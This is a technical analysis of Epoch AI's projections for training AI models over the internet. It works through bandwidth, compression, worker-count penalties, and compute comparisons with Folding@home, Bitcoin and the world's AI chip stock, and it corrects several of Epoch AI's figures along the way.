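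## What could limit the growth: links, number of workers and available computing power

A trend line does not show where growth will stop. Training runs over the internet could stop growing because connections are too slow, because adding workers lowers the model's quality too much, or because people contribute too little computing power.

### Scaling up INTELLECT-1

To see how far existing links could stretch, Epoch AI asked how large a model INTELLECT-1's participants could have trained over the same connections. They trained 10 billion parameters and exchanged all values at 8 bits each, every 100 inner steps. The projection makes two changes:

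- **Compression.** Using 4 bits instead of 8 halves each update, and sending only a quarter of the values cuts it by another factor of four. A model 8 times larger then fits the same link, and a run can use 64 times the compute.
- **Overlap.** The participants computed for 38 minutes and then waited about 7 minutes for the exchange. Sending data in the background allows a model about twice as large again, with 4 times the compute.

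Together, these changes give a model of 160 billion parameters and about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 32 times as much as Covenant-72B.

The compression step overstates the saving because a worker that sends a quarter of its values must also send their positions. Using one bit per parameter to mark whether its value is included raises the total from 1 bit per parameter to 2. This reduces the saving from 8x to 4x, and even perfect coding of the positions would raise it only to 4.4x.

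The factor of 64 also holds only if the training data grows in proportion to the model. INTELLECT-1 was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so a model 8 times larger would need 8 trillion tokens at that ratio. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, it would need 1.6 trillion, and the compute would rise only 13-fold.

Covenant-72B came close to the projected size, but with very different settings:

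| | INTELLECT-1 | Projection, before overlap | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 80 billion | 72.7 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 8 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Compute (FLOP) | 6.0 × 10²² | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Values sent | 100% | 25% | 1.56% |
| Bits per value, without position | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Inner steps per exchange | 100 | 100 | 30 |

Covenant-72B used only 8 times the compute of INTELLECT-1 because it trained on nearly the same number of tokens. Its updates took about 0.22 bits per parameter, including positions, which is roughly a ninth of the 2 bits that the projection's settings would actually need. The updates had to be small because every participant downloaded everyone else's.

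### The overlap formula

Doubling the model size does not simply double the transfer time, because a larger run also uses more chips, which finish each round sooner. Epoch AI's footnote takes this into account. If the model grows by a factor of n:

- The work per token grows by n.
- The batch grows by n^0.3, because Epoch AI assumes that it rises with the 0.3 power of the amount of data.
- The computing power grows by n², to finish the larger run in the same time.
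- The transfer grows by n.

The computing time per round therefore changes by n × n^0.3 / n² = n^−0.7. The exchange stays hidden as long as it takes no longer than the computing:

38 × n^−0.7 = 7 × n

n = (38 / 7)^(1/1.7) ≈ 2.7

The last line of the footnote has 35/7, which would give 2.6, so the 35 is probably a misprint. The main text gives the result as 2, rounded down to be cautious.

A more important problem is that Epoch AI shortens the rounds only in the overlap step. The 8-fold larger model would also need more chips, and its rounds would be shorter too. Applying the formula to both steps at once gives:

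38 × n^−0.7 = 7 × n / 8

n ≈ 9.2

The model could then be 9 times larger and use 85 times the compute, instead of 16 times larger with 256 times the compute. If compression saves a realistic 4.4x, the model could be 6.5 times larger with 42 times the compute, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is still five times as much as Covenant-72B used.

The result depends heavily on where the participants are. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) gives a median exchange time of 103 seconds when all machines were in the United States, 382 seconds with Europe included, and 469 seconds across three continents. At 103 seconds, overlap alone would allow a model about 6 times larger, rather than 2.7 times.

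There is some evidence that overlap and compression work together. Sarfi and colleagues split a 1-billion-parameter model into three fragments and synchronised them at different times with SparseLoCo. Peak traffic fell by a factor of three, and the final loss was the same to two decimal places.

Neither technique helps a new machine join. In INTELLECT-1, new machines took 30 to 60 minutes to copy the model and optimiser state from another participant, while the others paused. This was tolerable because machines joined only every few days. Copying a model 8 times larger would take 4 to 8 hours. The team also tried continuing training during the copy, which worked but caused small jumps in the new machines' loss.

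### Downloads grow with the number of workers

INTELLECT-1's machines ran an all-reduce around a ring, which keeps the traffic per machine at about twice the size of the model no matter how many machines join. Sparse updates lose most of their advantage in a ring, because workers choose different positions to send and the sum comes to include nearly all of them. If 14 workers each choose a quarter of the positions at random, 98% of all positions appear in the sum.

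With Covenant-72B's separate downloads, uploads stay at 2 GB, but downloads grow in proportion to the number of workers. The last column gives the speed a worker would need if the download could run in the background during an entire 20-minute round:

| Workers | Download per round | Speed needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38 GB | 0.25 Gb/s |
| 100 | 197 GB | 1.3 Gb/s |
| 1,000 | 2 TB | 13 Gb/s |
| 10,000 | 20 TB | 130 Gb/s |

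The organisers avoided this growth by admitting at most 20 updates per round. A server could instead average all the updates and send back only the result. At 4 bits per parameter, the average takes 36 GB regardless of the number of workers, about the same as 19 separate updates.

A single server could not send 36 GB to each of 10,000 workers in 20 minutes, since that would take 2.4 Tb/s. A hierarchy could. Suppose the workers form 100 groups of 100, each with its own server:

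1. Each group server collects 100 updates of 2 GB and adds them up.
2. It sends a 36 GB sum to a central server.
3. The central server combines the 100 sums and returns the average to the group servers.
4. Each group server passes the average on to its 100 workers.

The servers would need links of about 100 Gb/s and the workers about 1 Gb/s to finish all four transfers within one round. These speeds are ordinary in data centres, but most homes lack them. Jaghouar and colleagues already used a tree of relay servers to distribute new parameters for INTELLECT-2, but those servers only copied files. In a tree that adds up updates, the servers must compress the sums again, which introduces further errors.

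Summing updates also makes cheating harder to detect. Gauntlet scores individual updates, so each group would need its own validator, which the other groups would have to trust.

If such a hierarchy worked, links would allow fairly large runs. A worker with a 1 Gb/s connection can download a 4-bit average for 300 billion parameters in 20 minutes. Training a model that size at 20 tokens per parameter takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A 10 Gb/s business connection raises the limits to 3 trillion parameters and 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, slightly more than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. These are upper limits, because they assume that communication overlaps perfectly with computation and that rounds stay 20 minutes long. A worker would also need about 24 TB of memory for 3 trillion parameters, even at 8 bytes each. Epoch AI's optimism about bandwidth is therefore reasonable for well-equipped organisations,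 but much less reasonable for people at home.

### Extrapolating from 8 workers to 10,000

Epoch AI takes the penalty for going from 1 to 8 workers, equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of 1.5, and extends it to 10,000 workers. This assumes that every 8-fold increase in workers multiplies the penalty by the same factor:

penalty = 1.5^(log 10,000 / log 8) = 1.5^4.43 ≈ 6

A network of 10,000 workers would then need six times the compute of a single cluster to train an equally good model. Epoch AI presents this only as a naive estimate, and small changes in the starting value have a large effect:

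| Penalty for 8 workers | Source of the value | Penalty for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 2.4-billion-parameter models | 3x |
| 1.5x | Epoch AI | 6x |
| 1.6x | Formula fitted to all model sizes | 9x |
| 2.2x | 35-million-parameter models | 33x |

The data behind all four rows come from Charles and colleagues, who tested 1, 2, 4 and 8 workers. Their tests cover three doublings in the number of workers, and the extrapolation adds more than ten further doublings.

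Charles and colleagues' data do not settle the shape of the curve either. They tested four formulas on the losses of 2.4-billion-parameter models left out of the fit. The simple power law was off by 0.44% on average, and the best formula by 0.25%. The best formula multiplies the removable part of the loss by the same factor for each additional worker. It fits well up to 8 workers but gives absurdly high losses for 10,000. They leave the correct form as an open problem.

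Experiments with more workers suggest that the power law is too optimistic, at least for small models. Sarfi and colleagues trained 512-million-parameter models with up to 32 workers. By the conversion used earlier for DiLoCo, these are the amounts of compute needed to match data parallelism, with SparseLoCo sending its best share of values in each case:

| Method | 8 workers | 16 workers | 32 workers |
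|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, H = 15 | 1.7x | 1.8x | 2.6x |
| DiLoCo, H = 50 | 2.4x | 3.7x | 5.7x |
| DiLoCo, H = 100 | 3.7x | 6.1x | 13x |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15 | 1.1x | 1.5x | 1.8x |
| SparseLoCo, H = 50 | 2.0x | 2.3x | 4.0x |
| SparseLoCo, H = 100 | 2.6x | 4.0x | 10x |

With 32 workers and H = 50, DiLoCo's penalty is already close to the 6x that Epoch AI gives for 10,000 workers. However, these runs were short, which exaggerates the penalty from long intervals between synchronizations. The penalty also falls as models grow, but nobody has measured whether this outweighs the effect of adding workers for a very large model trained by thousands of them.

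Batch size may be a harder limit. Each Covenant-72B participant processed about 390,000 tokens per inner step. If 10,000 participants did the same, each step would cover 3.9 billion tokens, 62 times DeepSeek-V3's largest batch. They would process 1.1 trillion tokens in 280 steps, or only nine rounds of averaging.

The organisers could instead keep the total batch at 63 million tokens, but each participant would then finish 30 inner steps in about 19 seconds rather than 20 minutes. Participants would need links 62 times faster, or would have to synchronise only once every 1,900 steps or so. The formula by Charles and colleagues allows larger batches with more workers, but the best batch for 10,000 workers is only 23 times as large as the best batch for one.

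Organisers can avoid much of this penalty by forming fewer, larger workers, because it depends on the number of separately trained copies of the model, not on the number of machines. A company could contribute a whole cluster as one worker, or weaker machines could share one copy in a pipeline, as in Pluralis's runs. With Covenant-72B's hardware and efficiency, 10,000 workers would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. A hundred workers with 800 chips each could perform the same amount of computation, with a penalty of about 2.5x by Epoch AI's method.

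### Volunteers on the scale of Folding@home

To estimate how much computing power a network could attract, Epoch AI starts with Folding@home, a project in which volunteers' computers simulate proteins. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, more than the 500 fastest supercomputers of the time combined. In 100 days, that speed gives:

2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

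This is 44 times Covenant-72B's compute, but only about a forty-fifth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

Protein simulation and model training are not directly comparable. Epoch AI does not say which number format the 2.43 × 10¹⁸ figure is based on. Scientific simulations generally use 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, and many chips are several times faster with the 16-bit numbers common in training, so the figure may understate the speed available for training. But the calculation also assumes that peak computing power lasts for 100 days and counts every operation as useful training, whereas training Covenant-72B used only about 23% of its chips' peak speed.

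Volunteer computing differs from training even more in how the work is divided. The company Gensyn also cites SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life, and BOINC, a general platform for volunteer computing, as models for decentralised training. In all these projects, a computer can work on its own task for hours without needing anyone else's result. A volunteer with a slow connection or an old graphics card can therefore still contribute, which is rarely true in training.

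Better hardware makes Folding@home's peak computing power much easier to reach now than it was then. Pluralis-8B averaged about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If its 60 outside contributors supplied 44% of that, each provided an average of about 6.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, and about 37,000 such machines would match Folding@home's peak. A machine that draws half a kilowatt would use about $180 of electricity in 100 days, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Many enthusiasts could afford this, but Pluralis has so far admitted only 60 at a time.

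### Investment on the scale of Bitcoin

Epoch AI's second comparison is Bitcoin, whose miners earn money by performing vast numbers of calculations. The mining company IREN told investors that it costs $30 million to build one exahash per second of capacity (10¹⁸ calculations per second). The whole network performed about 943 exahashes per second, so its equipment was worth about $28 billion, which Epoch AI rounds to $30 billion.

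That much money would pay for an AI data centre of about 1 gigawatt. With 8-bit numbers and 30% utilisation, such a site delivers about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. Epoch AI's figure is 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about three times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. A run with 16-bit numbers would get about half as much computation.

The comparison uses money because Bitcoin's specialised machines cannot train models. Comparing electricity would give a very different result. IREN's figure of 15 joules per terahash implies that the Bitcoin network drew about 14 gigawatts. Mining equipment costs about $2 billion per gigawatt, while Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt AI design costs about $24 billion per gigawatt. Jaghouar and colleagues cite Bitcoin's power of over 10 gigawatts as evidence that pooled AI training could exceed any central facility. But an AI network of that size would cost more than $240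 billion, about eight times what Bitcoin's miners have invested.

Bitcoin also grew more slowly than the 20x trend. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, it took 12 years to go from a few personal computers to 10 gigawatts. If the first computers drew about 1 kilowatt in total, its power use grew an average of 3.8x a year.

### The world's AI chips

The third comparison is with the total stock of AI chips, which Epoch AI put at 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak speed of an NVIDIA H100 with 8-bit numbers, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

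That count is already out of date. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were operating. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the largest AI data centres had a capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or 27% of all deployed AI compute, which implies a total of about 44 million.

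At 30% utilisation, 44 million H100-equivalents could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. No single run could use them all. Epoch AI estimates that runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months become inefficient, even inside data centres, because the chips spend too long moving data. But 1% of the stock would match the Bitcoin estimate. The chips that contributed to Covenant-72B were equivalent to about 300 H100s, or 0.002% of the H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025.

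H100-equivalents are useful for comparing AI chips, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls them an imperfect proxy because they are based on specifications on paper. If a run uses 16-bit numbers and reaches only Covenant-72B's utilisation, each H100-equivalent delivers about 40% of the computing power assumed above. The database covers dedicated AI chips, so it leaves out the gaming cards that most contributors to Pluralis-8B used, which may matter more to volunteer projects than any chip it includes.

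Epoch AI suggested that a significant fraction of the stock of computing power could be idle for long periods. Evidence from 2026 makes this less likely. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Prices for renting chips have risen about 30% in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Most of the chips also belong to companies with little reason to lend them. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025. The other 29% was about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. A network that attracted 1% of those could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilisation, over 600 times the computation used to train Covenant-72B.

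Computing power may become harder for other developers to get. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they start from 20% and their compute grows a third faster than the world total each year, they will use about 80% within five years.

The world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, though You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown only 2.5x a year since 2024. If internet runs kept a constant share of the stock, they would grow about 3x a year. To grow 20x a year, they would have to raise their share about sixfold every year, which would take it from 0.002% to 1% in about three and a half years.

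### Who would pay

Covenant-72B's participants spent an estimated $2.7 million on computing. At the same cost per FLOP, a run at Folding@home's scale would cost about $120 million, and one using 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP about $17 billion. Higher utilisation and fewer rejected updates would lower these costs, and higher rental prices would raise them.

A well-funded company could afford the first sum, but it could instead rent a cluster and avoid the penalties of slow links. An internet run makes financial sense mainly if participants accept less than the market price for their computing power, because they believe in the project, have hardware with no better use, or expect a cryptocurrency token to rise in value. INTELLECT-1 relied on 30 sponsors, both companies and individuals.

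Bitcoin pays its miners automatically in a currency they can sell. A model brings in money only if people pay to use it, which is hard to arrange when anyone can download the model, as with Covenant-72B. Frontier companies already have paying customers and can spend far more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, more than Epoch AI's estimate of the value of all Bitcoin mining equipment.

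### How long the headroom would last

From the Folding@home and Bitcoin comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that the largest networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times and, with longer training, use 50 to 5,000 times more compute. It adds that the current rate of growth could therefore last 3 to 6 years. The compute range is consistent with its inputs, but the number of years is not:

years = log(headroom) / log(growth per year)

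| Growth per year | 50x headroom | 5,000x headroom |
|---|---|---|
| 20x | 1.3 years | 2.8 years |
| 11x | 1.6 years | 3.6 years |
| 5x | 2.4 years | 5.3 years |
| 4x | 2.8 years | 6.1 years |

At 20x a year, the headroom lasts 1.3 to 2.8 years. Epoch AI's figure of 3 to 6 years matches growth of 4x a year, the ratio between its growth rates for internet runs (20x) and centralised runs (5x). Epoch AI may have used that ratio by mistake. The ratio is correct for calculating when internet runs would catch up with the largest centralised runs, which are also growing, but not when they would reach a fixed ceiling. The ceilings do rise somewhat as chips improve. If a fixed budget buys 30% more computing power each year, the headroom at 20x a year lasts 1.4 to 3.1 years.

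The 30-fold lower bound also conflicts with Epoch AI's figure of 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, because Folding@home's peak was only 2.7 times that. The run's own data imply 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and Folding@home's peak was 35 times that, which fits the bound.

The larger number may come from an overstated chip speed. Sarfi and colleagues list 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as the 16-bit speed of a B200, twice the value used here. At that speed, the chips of the 24.4 active participants would have a combined peak of 8.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

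If Covenant-72B's record still stands in December 2026 and growth then resumes at a slower rate of 5x a year, internet runs would reach the Folding@home estimate in spring 2029 and the Bitcoin estimate in 2032.
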